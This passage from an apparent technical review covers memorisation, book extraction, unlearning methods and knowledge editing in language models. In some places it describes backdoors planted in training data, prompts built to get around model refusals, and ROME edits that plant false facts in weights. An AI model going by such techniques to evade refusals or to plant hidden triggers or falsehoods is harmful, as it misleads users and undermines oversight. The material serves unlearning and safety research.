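Requiring an exact match misses memorised text that a model reproduces with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted 50-token continuations that differed from the original by at most five inserted, deleted or substituted tokens. On Wikipedia text, the standard test extracted 0.61 per cent of passages from OLMo 2 32B. Using output probabilities and allowing near matches raised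 this to at least 2.57 per cent. For *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages counted as extracted only when near matches were allowed, and 1,289 of those had no chance of appearing exactly. In one passage, the likely output differed from the book only in the spacing around a dash. An unlearning test that looked only for exact matches could class such a passage as forgotten.

### Memorised but out of reach

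*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replaces a fixed threshold with a comparison. The tester scores a candidate passage *s*, usually by its probability, and then scores *N* control passages of the same kind that the model cannot have seen. The test statistic is

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high as } s}{N + 1}$$

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. A tester who accepts false alarms for 1 per cent of unseen passages could then call the candidate memorised. Comparing the candidate with controls also guards against prompts that contain the answer. A model told to repeat a paragraph will repeat an unseen one just as well, so the candidate will not score unusually high against the controls.

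To test single books, the researchers paired each one with a later book by the same author. After removing quotations from older works, they used the later book's highest score as the threshold. For *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold was 10<sup>−21</sup>, and passages covering 68.5 per cent of the book exceeded it. But a passage exactly at the threshold would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts to produce. Passages that the model would almost certainly produce within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3 per cent of the book, or 18.7 per cent with near matches. The researchers therefore use "extractable memorisation" only for passages that exceed the threshold and appear within a realistic number of attempts.

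An unlearning method could exploit this gap. Suppose it lowered the probability of a passage in *The Da Vinci Code* from 0.5 to 10<sup>−15</sup>. Nobody would see the model recite the passage from that prompt again, but it would still be a million times more probable than the most predictable passage in the later book. If the standard is a model that never trained on the novel, the method would have suppressed the text without removing it.

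### How much of a book comes back

The 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues covered 14 open models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated by file-sharing and that several developers used for training. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book and recorded the share of the book's characters that fell inside at least one extracted suffix.

Memorisation varied widely between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, and for most of the 200 books the covered share was below 2 per cent. But coverage was about 96 per cent for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and almost complete for George Orwell's *1984*. For 43 per cent of the Harry Potter novel, the model produced the exact suffix at least half the time. The researchers also generated a nearly exact copy of the whole novel,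 with a similarity to the original of 0.992 out of 1.

Memorisation was generally higher in larger models and for popular books, but it also depended on how the developer trained the model. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had memorised about 4 and 6 per cent.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the same Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. Most of their other attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures are not a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused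 to continue after the first chapter, so the small share extracted from it is weak evidence of how much of the book its weights hold.

A model may reproduce parts of a book it never trained on. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, but it could complete passages in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* that quote the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The quoted words appear in many other places, so retraining a model without Coates's book would probably not stop it from reproducing them.

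### Recitation and general language ability

If some weights only stored memorized text, a developer could delete them and lose only that text. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argue that no such separate store exists. They took partly trained copies of Pythia, a family of open models, and continued training them in two versions on the same data, but inserted new passages at controlled intervals in only one. The other version showed how the model would behave without training on those passages. The passages were 100 pieces of web text published after Pythia's data was collected, each 256 tokens long, along with copies in which the tokens were shuffled.

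Models memorised little of a passage after a single exposure. At its peak, a model with 6.9 billion weights could reproduce an average of 12 tokens of an inserted passage and about five of a shuffled one. Some passages in Pythia's original training data had seemed to be memorised after a single appearance, but the researchers found other explanations. About half of these passages were templates, such as standard notices, where the prompt already supplied the part that varied.

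Models from later in training memorised longer stretches of text than models from earlier in training, even when the text was repeated the same number of times. The models also memorised ordinary text better than shuffled text in all but one comparison. These results suggest that a model stores part of a passage and fills in the rest from what it has learned about the language. If it just linked each passage to an unusual string of words, shuffled text should have been easy to memorise.

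Huang and colleagues looked at about 2,000 recited tokens in a model with 160 million weights. A version that had never seen the passages still predicted about a quarter of the tokens correctly. For the others, the researchers transplanted internal activations into this version from the one that had memorised the passages. In most layers, more than half of the transplants that produced the next memorised token still worked when the receiving model processed them with its own weights, which had learned only general language. In a few layers, mostly early ones, the share was only about 30 per cent, so these layers probably hold some information specific to the passages. The transplants seldom produced more than one or two correct tokens in a row.

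The same study tested whether unlearning still works when the prompt changes. It used earlier methods to make GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, forget 50-token continuations, then tried about 1,000 variants of each prompt, which started or stopped at a different point or replaced a word with a similar one. After gradient ascent, the model reproduced an average of 19 tokens when given the original prompt, 35 with the most effective shifted prompt and 31 with the most effective reworded one. For gradient ascent and a method that fine-tunes only a few weights, the share of continuations reproduced in full rose from 22 to 56 per cent. Removing selected neurons was more robust, with the count rising from 4 tokens to 14, but it often made the model repeat itself.

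Taking the best of 1,000 attempts would raise the numbers somewhat even if no variant were better than the original prompt. But someone trying to recover a text can also make 1,000 attempts, so a test on one prompt overstates how much of the text has been removed.

### Splitting the weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found more separation than this would suggest. They started from the curvature of the training loss, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The loss rises steeply in some directions and barely in others, which are called flat.

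The loss on a single memorised passage is sharply curved, because a small change to the weights can break an exact recitation. But different passages depend on different directions in weight space. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and zero in the directions used by the others. Averaged over all 1,000 passages, the curvature in each of these directions is only 0.1. A direction that helps with grammar in every passage might have a curvature of 1 each time, so its average is also 1. On average, the loss is therefore flatter in the directions used for recitation than in those used for shared abilities.

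Calculating the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix *W*, they recorded the activations *a* entering it and the gradients *g* at its output, which show how the loss responds to changes there. They averaged these over about 20 million tokens:

$$A = \text{average of } aa^{\top}, \qquad G = \text{average of } gg^{\top}$$

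Each of these two matrices has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and a number for each direction, its eigenvalue. If *G* has eigenvectors *u<sub>i</sub>* with eigenvalues *λ<sub>i</sub>*, and *A* has eigenvectors *v<sub>j</sub>* with eigenvalues *μ<sub>j</sub>*, then the weight matrix is a sum of components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$$

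The average curvature of each component is approximately *λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>*. The researchers ranked the components by this product, kept the highest-ranked ones that together made up 60 per cent of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B. The method needs no forget set, although they used examples of memorised text to choose the layers.

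Before the edit, the model recited 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised web passages, continuing each for 48 tokens. Afterwards it recited 3.4 per cent. For famous historical quotations, where the test asked for only the last eight tokens, the share fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Ability | Share of original performance left |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
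| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with a source supplied | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The damage to arithmetic could be very specific. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. The edit reduced accuracy most on rarer kinds of facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. The edit also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8.

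Merullo and colleagues leave open why arithmetic suffers. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. In either case, small changes to the weights involved would barely affect the loss averaged over many examples. The method finds weights that matter to few examples, and the model uses those weights for rare facts and sums as well as recited passages.

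An experiment with an image classifier supports this reading. The researchers gave 10 per cent of its training images random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. The edit reduced the share of wrong labels the classifier reproduced from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. Removing the memorised labels did no harm because they were useless, whereas much of what depends on the same kind of weights in a language model is useful.

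These results conflict with Huang and colleagues less than they first appear to, because the separation is a matter of degree. In one layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23 per cent more strongly to memorised text than to other text. Changing where the prompt started doubled the average length recited after the edit, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed anything, and they expect that further training could bring memorised text back.

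### Preventing recitation or removing it later

Since memorisation usually takes repetition, a developer can reduce it by removing duplicates from the training data. But Meeus and colleagues' experiment showed that near-copies also help a model learn exact wording, and well-known passages legitimately appear in many documents. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a better model will memorise more from the same number of repetitions.

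Other methods change the training itself. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) compared three of these with three kinds of fine-tuning and eleven unlearning methods in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*. They planted unwanted sequences in the training data of small models, then measured how many the models reproduced. Some of the sequences were ordinary text with random changes to the tokens. The table gives results for these altered sequences in a four-layer model, with the time each method took. Lower perplexity is better.

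| Method | Sequences recited | Perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 13.1% | 56.9 | – |
| *During training* | | | |
| Spectral norm regularisation | 16.5% | 57.6 | 2,419 |
| Loss truncation | 12.9% | 57.3 | 11,811 |
| Example-tied dropout | 0% | Infinite | 2,577 |
| *After training* | | | |
| Fine-tuning on corrected sequences | 0% | 74.8 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning on all other data | 0% | 51.7 | 3,647 |
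| BalancedSubnet (unlearning) | 0% | 57.2 | 93 |

Spectral norm regularisation discourages weights that make a model overly sensitive to small changes in its input, and loss truncation skips the examples the model predicts worst. Neither helped here. In a model trained on number sequences, spectral norm regularisation cut recitation of the altered sequences from 34.7 to 0.05 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy, but it failed against a second kind of planted sequence, a backdoor, in which a trigger makes the model repeat one token.

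Example-tied dropout is the most direct attempt to confine memorized text to its own weights. It reserves some weights for individual examples during training, and the developer deletes those weights at the end. The method had worked earlier in image classifiers. In the language models tested, it stopped the recitation, but the remaining model could not predict ordinary text.

The methods applied after training did better. Fine-tuning on the other data removed the planted sequences and even improved the model, but took about an hour for a very small one. BalancedSubnet, which Sakarvadia and colleagues introduced, searches for and deletes weights that are necessary for the unwanted sequences but not for other text. It was also the only one of the eleven unlearning methods that removed backdoors from the language model, though doing so raised perplexity from 63.2 to 71.9. The other ten left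 at least 93 per cent of the backdoors in place. Planted errors are also easier to remove than a novel, because a novel shares most of its phrasing with text that the model should still be able to write.

When Merullo and colleagues applied BalancedSubnet to OLMo-2 7B, it suppressed text well beyond the forget set. They trained BalancedSubnet on about 500 memorised web passages and tested it on about 500 others, of which the model then recited only 6 per cent. The model's recitation of historical quotations fell from 99.9 to 60 per cent. Merullo and colleagues count this spread as a strength because they want to reduce recitation in general, but it is over-forgetting when the request is to delete particular texts. The curvature edit is even less suited to such a request, because it offers no way to remove one book while keeping the Gettysburg Address.

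Developers can therefore stop most recitation of known passages with fairly little computation, and logical reasoning can survive almost intact. But they cannot yet do this reliably or without side effects in a large language model. Text that seems gone may return under a different prompt, and the treatment can weaken arithmetic, recall of rare facts and recitation of unrelated passages. This loss of facts is a separate issue from whether a model can still convey a deleted text's content.

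## Whether deleting a text deletes what it says

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), an early and widely cited paper on removing books from a language model, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to remove the Harry Potter novels, and what the model had learned from them, from Llama-2-7B. They trained the model to continue the text with generic words, as a model not trained on the novels might. They chose this method because gradient ascent would also have suppressed the ordinary English in the books.

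To find those words, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on the novels again. A word that became more probable in this copy was likely to be specific to the books, so they lowered its score in the original model's predictions:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha \max(0,\; v_{\text{copy}} - v_{\text{original}})$$

Each *v* is a list of scores for the possible next tokens, which the model converts into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. They also used GPT-4 to compile a dictionary of names and terms from the books with generic replacements, and recorded what the model predicted after the replacements were made. They then fine-tuned the original model to make these generic predictions on the real text.

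Eldan and Russinovich reported that about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning removed a model's ability to produce or recall Harry Potter content, while its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the fine-tuned model more widely in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Its continuations still showed little familiarity with the books, which was the original measure of success. But it answered questions about Harry Potter about as well as the untreated model, and its activations held a similar amount of knowledge about the books. It had also lost some knowledge of related subjects.

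### Separate scores for reciting and answering

MUSE, a benchmark that Shi, Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures these two abilities separately. One part uses the Harry Potter novels and another uses BBC news articles. Like TOFU, the earlier benchmark of invented authors, it compares the treated model with one fine-tuned on the retain set alone. For the novels, the retain set comes from a Harry Potter fan encyclopaedia, so a method must remove the books while keeping much of what is known about their world.

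The recitation score compares the model's continuation of a passage with the real one. The question score compares the model's answers about the passages with the correct answers. Both run from 0 to 100 and measure the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A third score repeats the question test on the retain set.

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for several methods. The table shows the versions that use KL divergence as the retain loss. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that omits the comparison to the original model.

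| Model | Novels: reciting | Novels: questions | News: reciting | News: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 99.7 | 47.1 | 57.9 | 64.4 |
| Retrained reference | 14.4 | 30.3 | 20.2 | 32.8 |
| NPO | 54.4 | 36.7 | 33.0 | 56.2 |
| SimNPO | 13.1 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 60.7 |
| Attention smoothing | 5.3 | 28.6 | 8.8 | 46.8 |

Leaving the novels out of fine-tuning lowered the retrained reference's recitation score by 85 points but its question score by only 17. Nearly two-thirds of the original question score therefore did not depend on fine-tuning on the novels. A method that perfectly deleted the books, and nothing else, would leave a model that could still answer many questions about them.

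SimNPO had the most uneven effect on the two abilities. With KL divergence on the retain set, it brought recitation of the novels slightly below the reference but lowered the question score only from 47.1 to 46.9, so a test of recitation alone would have suggested that the removal had worked. With the ordinary training loss on the retain set instead, the question score fell to 36.7, but recitation fell only to 25.8, and the score on retained questions dropped from 69.1 to 51.6, compared with 68.1 under KL divergence. A retain loss that protects encyclopaedia articles about Harry Potter may also protect the same facts when they come from the novels.

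NPO showed the split less consistently. On the news articles, it closed about two-thirds of the gap to the reference on recitation but only a quarter of the gap on questions. On the novels, it closed roughly half of each gap. Gradient ascent, even with a retain loss, brought both scores for the novels to zero, but it also brought the score on the retained questions to zero, so these results provide no evidence about selective removal.

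Zare Zade and colleagues designed their own method, attention smoothing, to remove facts as well as wording. Attention is the part of a language model that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. They copy the model and spread the copy's attention more evenly over the earlier tokens. In this copy, words that carry facts lose probability much faster than words such as "is" and "the". They then train the original model to imitate the copy on the forget set. This brought the question score close to the reference on the novels, but on the news articles the score stayed 14 points above the reference, even though recitation had dropped well below the reference.

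### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to 1, so lowering one must raise others. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the probability moves to answers that were already likely under the model, which are often paraphrases of the original answer.

In one example from the TOFU benchmark, a model had learned that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning with NPO, the probability score for this answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the overlap between the model's reply and the original answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20. But the model still gave the language she writes in, replying "She mainly writes in English."

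A simplified example with invented numbers and only four possible answers shows how this can happen. The third column shows the result when a method lowers the first answer's probability to 0.05 and the other three keep their relative proportions. The fourth column shows the result of lowering the probability of both answers that mention English.

| Answer | Before | First answer lowered | Both English answers lowered |
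|---|---|---|---|
| She typically writes her books in English | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| She mainly writes in English | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| She writes in Mandarin | 0.03 | 0.285 | 0.69 |
| I don't know | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.23 |

In the third column, the three remaining answers share 0.95 instead of 0.10, so each becomes 9.5 times as probable. The target sentence's probability has fallen by 94 per cent, but the chance that the model reveals the language has fallen only from 0.96 to 0.62. If the software always picks the most probable answer, the model still reveals the language every time.

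Gradient ascent can favour the paraphrase even more than this. If each answer had its own independent score *z*, one step of size η would change the scores as follows:

$$\Delta z_{\text{target}} = -\eta\,(1 - p_{\text{target}}), \qquad \Delta z_{k} = +\eta\, p_{k} \;\text{ for every other answer } k$$

Each alternative's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the first step would raise the score of "She mainly writes in English" twice as much as that of the Mandarin answer. In a real model the answers share weights, so lowering the score of one sentence can also lower the scores of similar ones. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

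Li and colleagues tested this on TOFU, removing 10 per cent of its fictional authors. They collected varied answers from the original model and sorted them into three groups by probability. A second language model judged the most probable group to be closest in meaning to the target answers. Early in training, both gradient ascent and NPO made this group more probable while making the target answers less so. Gradient ascent later damaged the model so badly that this group became improbable too, and the model answered questions by repeating the word "always". NPO kept the paraphrases probable throughout training, and its final answers were much closer in meaning to the original answers than a retrained model's were.

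The earlier TOFU result from Wang and colleagues seems to point the other way, because NPO lowered the score for rephrased answers from 0.41 to 0.08. But those rephrasings came with the benchmark, whereas Li and colleagues tracked the answers to which the model itself assigned the highest probability. A treated model could score badly on a paraphrase somebody else wrote and still generate its own. Tests for remaining content should therefore include reading what the model generates.

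### Lowering the paraphrases too

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose adding the model's own likely answers to the removal target. They call this bootstrapping, and they tested two versions.

The token version changes the target at each position in the unwanted answer. Ordinary gradient ascent lowers only the token that appears there. The new target is a mixture,

$$t = \lambda\, q + (1 - \lambda)\, e$$

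where *e* puts all its weight on the unwanted token and *q* is the model's current prediction, restricted to its *k* most probable tokens. The method lowers the probability of every token in the mixture according to its weight. If "English" is the unwanted token and "Anglophone" is among the likely alternatives, both go down.

The sequence version works on whole answers. For each question in the forget set, the researchers sample one to five replies from the model and treat them as additional text to remove. The last column of the table above corresponds to this version, and there the chance of an answer that mentions English has fallen to 0.08. The model's most likely answer is now false, as it might also be for a model that was not trained on anything about this invented author.

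With both versions, the target and its likely paraphrases became steadily less probable during training. The usual scores improved less. Li and colleagues combined forgetting and general usefulness into one score from 0 to 1. They used it to compare the sequence version with NPO in nine settings, covering three sizes of Llama model and three sizes of forget set. The sequence version scored higher in all nine, by 0.01 to 0.07. In the setting with the largest gain, the combined score rose from 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.62 for the retrained reference. Most of that gain came from usefulness, which rose from 0.57 to 0.70, while the forgetting score rose only from 0.49 to 0.53.

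Lowering the probability of every paraphrase suits TOFU, whose invented authors appear nowhere else. When other documents report the same fact, this method would also remove what the model learned from them.

### A novel and its fan fiction

Jia and colleagues class copyright requests under knowledge-level unlearning, so they want a model to lose what it derived from a text as well as the text itself. They argue that the standard tests mostly check for the supplied text and so miss what the model derived from it.

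In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and on fan fiction that readers had written about the novels' characters and worlds. They then used NPO to remove one novel, which they call Book X. Book X was published after the cutoff date of the model's original training data. The other 11 novels formed the retain set. The fan fiction was in neither the retain set nor the forget set.

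They then tested the fan fiction with Min-K% Prob, a membership inference test. It uses the probabilities a model assigns to the least probable tokens in a sentence, which tend to be higher if the model was trained on that sentence. The researchers also used the model's activations to measure how far each fan fiction sentence was from the 100 most similar sentences in Book X. Sentences further from those in the novel tended to look less forgotten.

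Jia and colleagues conclude that the test gives inconsistent verdicts on closely related material. The set-up allows a simpler explanation, that the model had trained on the fan fiction directly and nobody had tried to remove it. A membership test that finds traces of the fan fiction is correct, and it would also find them in a model trained on the fan fiction but not on Book X.

The main experiment uses newly generated sentences instead, so the model cannot have trained on them. The researchers produced these surrogate sentences in four steps:

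1. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the forget set.
2. They generated a continuation of each sentence in the forget set.
3. They repeatedly searched for changes that moved the new sentence's activations away from those of the forget set, and rephrased the result. The rephrasing favoured words that the fine-tuned copy found probable.
4. They discarded sentences that failed any of three filters.

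The first filter checked that a sentence was related to the forget set. Fine-tuning on the forget set had to raise the sentence's probability by more than it raised the probability of the least affected quarter of the forget set's own sentences. If fine-tuning on the novel makes a new sentence more probable, the model has generalised from the novel to that sentence. The second filter required the sentence's distance from the forget set to be at least 1.5 times the average distance within the set. The third removed ungrammatical text by requiring the original model to assign the sentence a reasonably high probability.

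The researchers did this for three forget sets, which were Book X, toxic comments from a news-comment platform and biology papers from the WMDP benchmark. They applied NPO and RMU to Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, which gave 18 treated models. They then scored each model on 100 surrogate sentences and on samples from the forget set, using seven metrics:

- Likelihood is the probability of the sentence.
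- Min-K% Prob, Min-K%++ and the zlib ratio are membership inference tests.
- The memorisation metric searches for a prompt that makes the model reproduce the sentence.
- Orthogonalisation estimates how removal changed the weights, reverses that change and checks whether the sentence becomes probable again.
- The logit lens reads predictions from an earlier layer, where the content may survive even if later layers suppress it.

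Jia and colleagues called two verdicts inconsistent if the average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. This happened in 77 of the 126 comparisons, or 61.1 per cent, and no metric was consistent in every setting. Of the 42 comparisons for each type of text, 38 were inconsistent for the novel, 22 for the biology papers and 17 for the toxic comments. The surrogate sentences usually looked less forgotten than the original text, but in nine of the 77 cases they looked more so.

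### Failed removal or an unspecified target

The procedure deliberately looks for sentences likely to produce a disagreement, so the figure of 61.1 per cent does not estimate how often related text survives removal. When Jia and colleagues relaxed the distance filter on Llama-3, so that surrogate sentences only had to be as far from the forget set as its own sentences were from one another, some of the differences nearly vanished. The differences grew as the required distance increased. The researchers describe the procedure as a way to find faults in a metric, and accept that passing it would not prove a metric sound.

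Jia and colleagues also don't compare their results with a model retrained without the text, which they consider too expensive for large language models. For Book X, it would have been practical. Llama-3's original training data did not include the novel, so repeating the fine-tuning without Book X would have been enough. The resulting model might also assign fairly high probability to many of the surrogate sentences, since they are fluent English on common fantasy themes and the third filter selects for probability. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the surrogate score is left over from Book X and how much reflects ordinary knowledge of the genre.

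Jia and colleagues consider whether the removal methods are to blame rather than the metrics. If so, they argue, a good metric should report the worst result across the forget set and related text. That is reasonable if the aim is to remove everything the novel taught. They do not recommend surrogate sentences when the aim is to delete exact data, such as someone's personal details. In that case, a difference between the two scores is not necessarily a fault.

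The experiments gave NPO and RMU a forget set but did not specify whether the aim was untraining or knowledge-level unlearning. If the aim is untraining, the score on a surrogate sentence should match that of a reference model, which the study lacks. If the aim is knowledge-level unlearning, the surrogates should look as forgotten as the novel, and most of the results for Book X are failures. The study is good evidence that success on the supplied text does not reliably extend to related text. It is weaker evidence that the methods failed, because that depends on the aim, which the forget set alone does not specify.

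### Quoting the books or describing them

If a forget set of passages mostly teaches a model to stop producing passages, a forget set that describes a subject might remove more of what the model knows about it. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing excerpts from the Harry Potter novels with textbook chapters about them as forget sets.

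The researchers generated the chapters with GPT-4o-mini, giving it little more than the name of the subject. The model divided the subject into 10 areas and wrote 20 points for each area at each of four levels, from primary school to doctorate. It then wrote five chapters on each of the 800 points. The researchers split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and used the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

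They tested the treated models with four-option multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. The table shows the three comparisons with consistent published figures and omits the other three, which contain repeated or mismatched numbers. Representation rerouting (RR), like RMU, alters internal activations, and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) is another fine-tuning method.

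| Model and method | Before removal | Novel excerpts | Textbook chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 75.6% | 36.8% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, RR | 75.6% | 31.6% | 25.5% |
| Mistral-7B, ELM | 71.7% | 53.9% | 36.0% |

In all three, the textbook chapters removed more knowledge of the novels than the novels' own text did. They could also do less damage to the model's other abilities. Applying RMU to Llama-3 with the excerpts reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.3 to 20.6 per cent, while using the textbook chapters reduced it only to 73.3 per cent. This may be because the novels are largely everyday narrative, which has much in common with word problems, while the textbook chapters focus on what is specific to the books.

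Covering the subject in many different ways seems to matter more than sounding like a textbook. Zhu and colleagues also generated chapters directly, without first listing areas, levels and points, and this text was more repetitive. With RR, it left Llama-3 answering 42.5 per cent of the questions correctly, a worse result than with the excerpts. The experiment did not measure recitation, so it cannot show whether using the chapters removed the novels' wording.

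Xu and colleagues measured both abilities on MUSE and added a third kind of forget set, written by the same model that has to forget. Their method, BiForget, has the model list characters and concepts from the novels, then answer questions and write about them. It also uses prompts designed to get around refusals, and keeps question-and-answer pairs that a membership test suggests the model has strongly memorised. This is meant to match the forget set to what that model can express, which a textbook written by another model might miss. The resulting set was about half as long as the novels' text and a fifth as long as the textbook set.

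With NPO and a KL retain loss, the three forget sets gave these scores:

| Forget set | Reciting | Questions | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the novels | 11.0 | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| Textbook chapters | 11.9 | 12.5 | 9.3 |
| Written by the model itself | 11.4 | 12.8 | 20.8 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |

Here neither the model-written set nor the textbook chapters removed more knowledge than the novels, but with the model-written set the model kept more of what it should have kept. With gradient ascent and a KL retain loss, the model-written set again preserved more, scoring 20.7 on retained questions against 12.0 for the novels' text. The novels' text removed more knowledge in that test, leaving a question score of 10.1 against 14.8. The model-written set did improve forgetting in other tests. On TOFU with 1 per cent of the authors removed, it raised NPO's score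 for matching the retrained reference from 0.27 to 0.33, and that of a method called OBLIVIATE from 0.08 to 0.92.

All three treated models in this table had lost most of their ability to answer the retained questions, and a model that damaged would recite little whatever the forget set contained. This damage could explain the textbook result, in which a forget set describing the novels stopped the model from reciting them almost as effectively as one containing their text. All three models also scored far below the reference on questions about the novels, so they had lost knowledge that deleting the books should have left in place.

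How strongly the method changes the model may matter more here than what the forget set contains. Zare Zade and colleagues also used NPO with a KL retain loss and the novels' text on MUSE, and their model scored 61.4 on retained questions, 54.4 on recitation and 36.7 on questions about the novels. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the same combination scored 14.5, 11.0 and 12.4 respectively. The gap between the two experiments is much larger than any difference between the three forget sets. A fair test of whether descriptions remove knowledge and quotations remove wording would have to compare models that had kept the same amount of other knowledge.

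## Single facts

A single fact is easier to specify than the contents of a novel. A novel's contents have no clear boundary, so it is hard to check that a method removed them and nothing else. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). A question gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to give the object. Researchers can then test the same fact while changing the wording, direction or language of the question.

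### Editing a fact

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that a new object replaces the old one. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method that later work still uses as a baseline, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They first looked for the activations involved in recalling a fact. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

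1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less probable.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but set one activation back to its clean value. If "Seattle" becomes much more probable, that activation matters for recalling the fact.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time.

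Meng and colleagues therefore treat a weight matrix *W* in one of the middle feed-forward blocks as a lookup table. A vector *k*, the key, represents the subject, and the matrix turns it into a vector *Wk*, the value, which carries information about that subject. To edit a fact, they calculate the subject's key *k*<sub>\*</sub> by averaging over short random texts that end with its name. They then search for a value *v*<sub>\*</sub> that makes the model predict the new object, with a penalty for changing its general description of the subject. Finally, they change the matrix so that *k*<sub>\*</sub> produces *v*<sub>\*</sub>:

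$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

*C* summarises how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by *k*<sub>\*</sub> gives exactly *v*<sub>\*</sub>. For any other key *k*, the output shifts by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited subject and close to zero for subjects with very different keys. If it were 0.1 for another tower, that tower's value would move a tenth as much as the Space Needle's. The edit therefore spreads to subjects that the model represents similarly.

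A rank-one update is the product of a single column of numbers and a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use this pattern to identify the edited layer, so an edit can leave evidence in the weights.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one for every edited statement and for 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer had the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. Each edit works in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

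The edits generalised best in roughly the layers that causal tracing had picked out, and Meng and colleagues take this as evidence that the facts are stored there. Later work casts doubt on this. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) among the evidence that an edit's success does not depend on targeting the weights that such techniques select. A successful edit in one layer may override a fact that the model stores elsewhere.

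### Replacing a fact and deleting it

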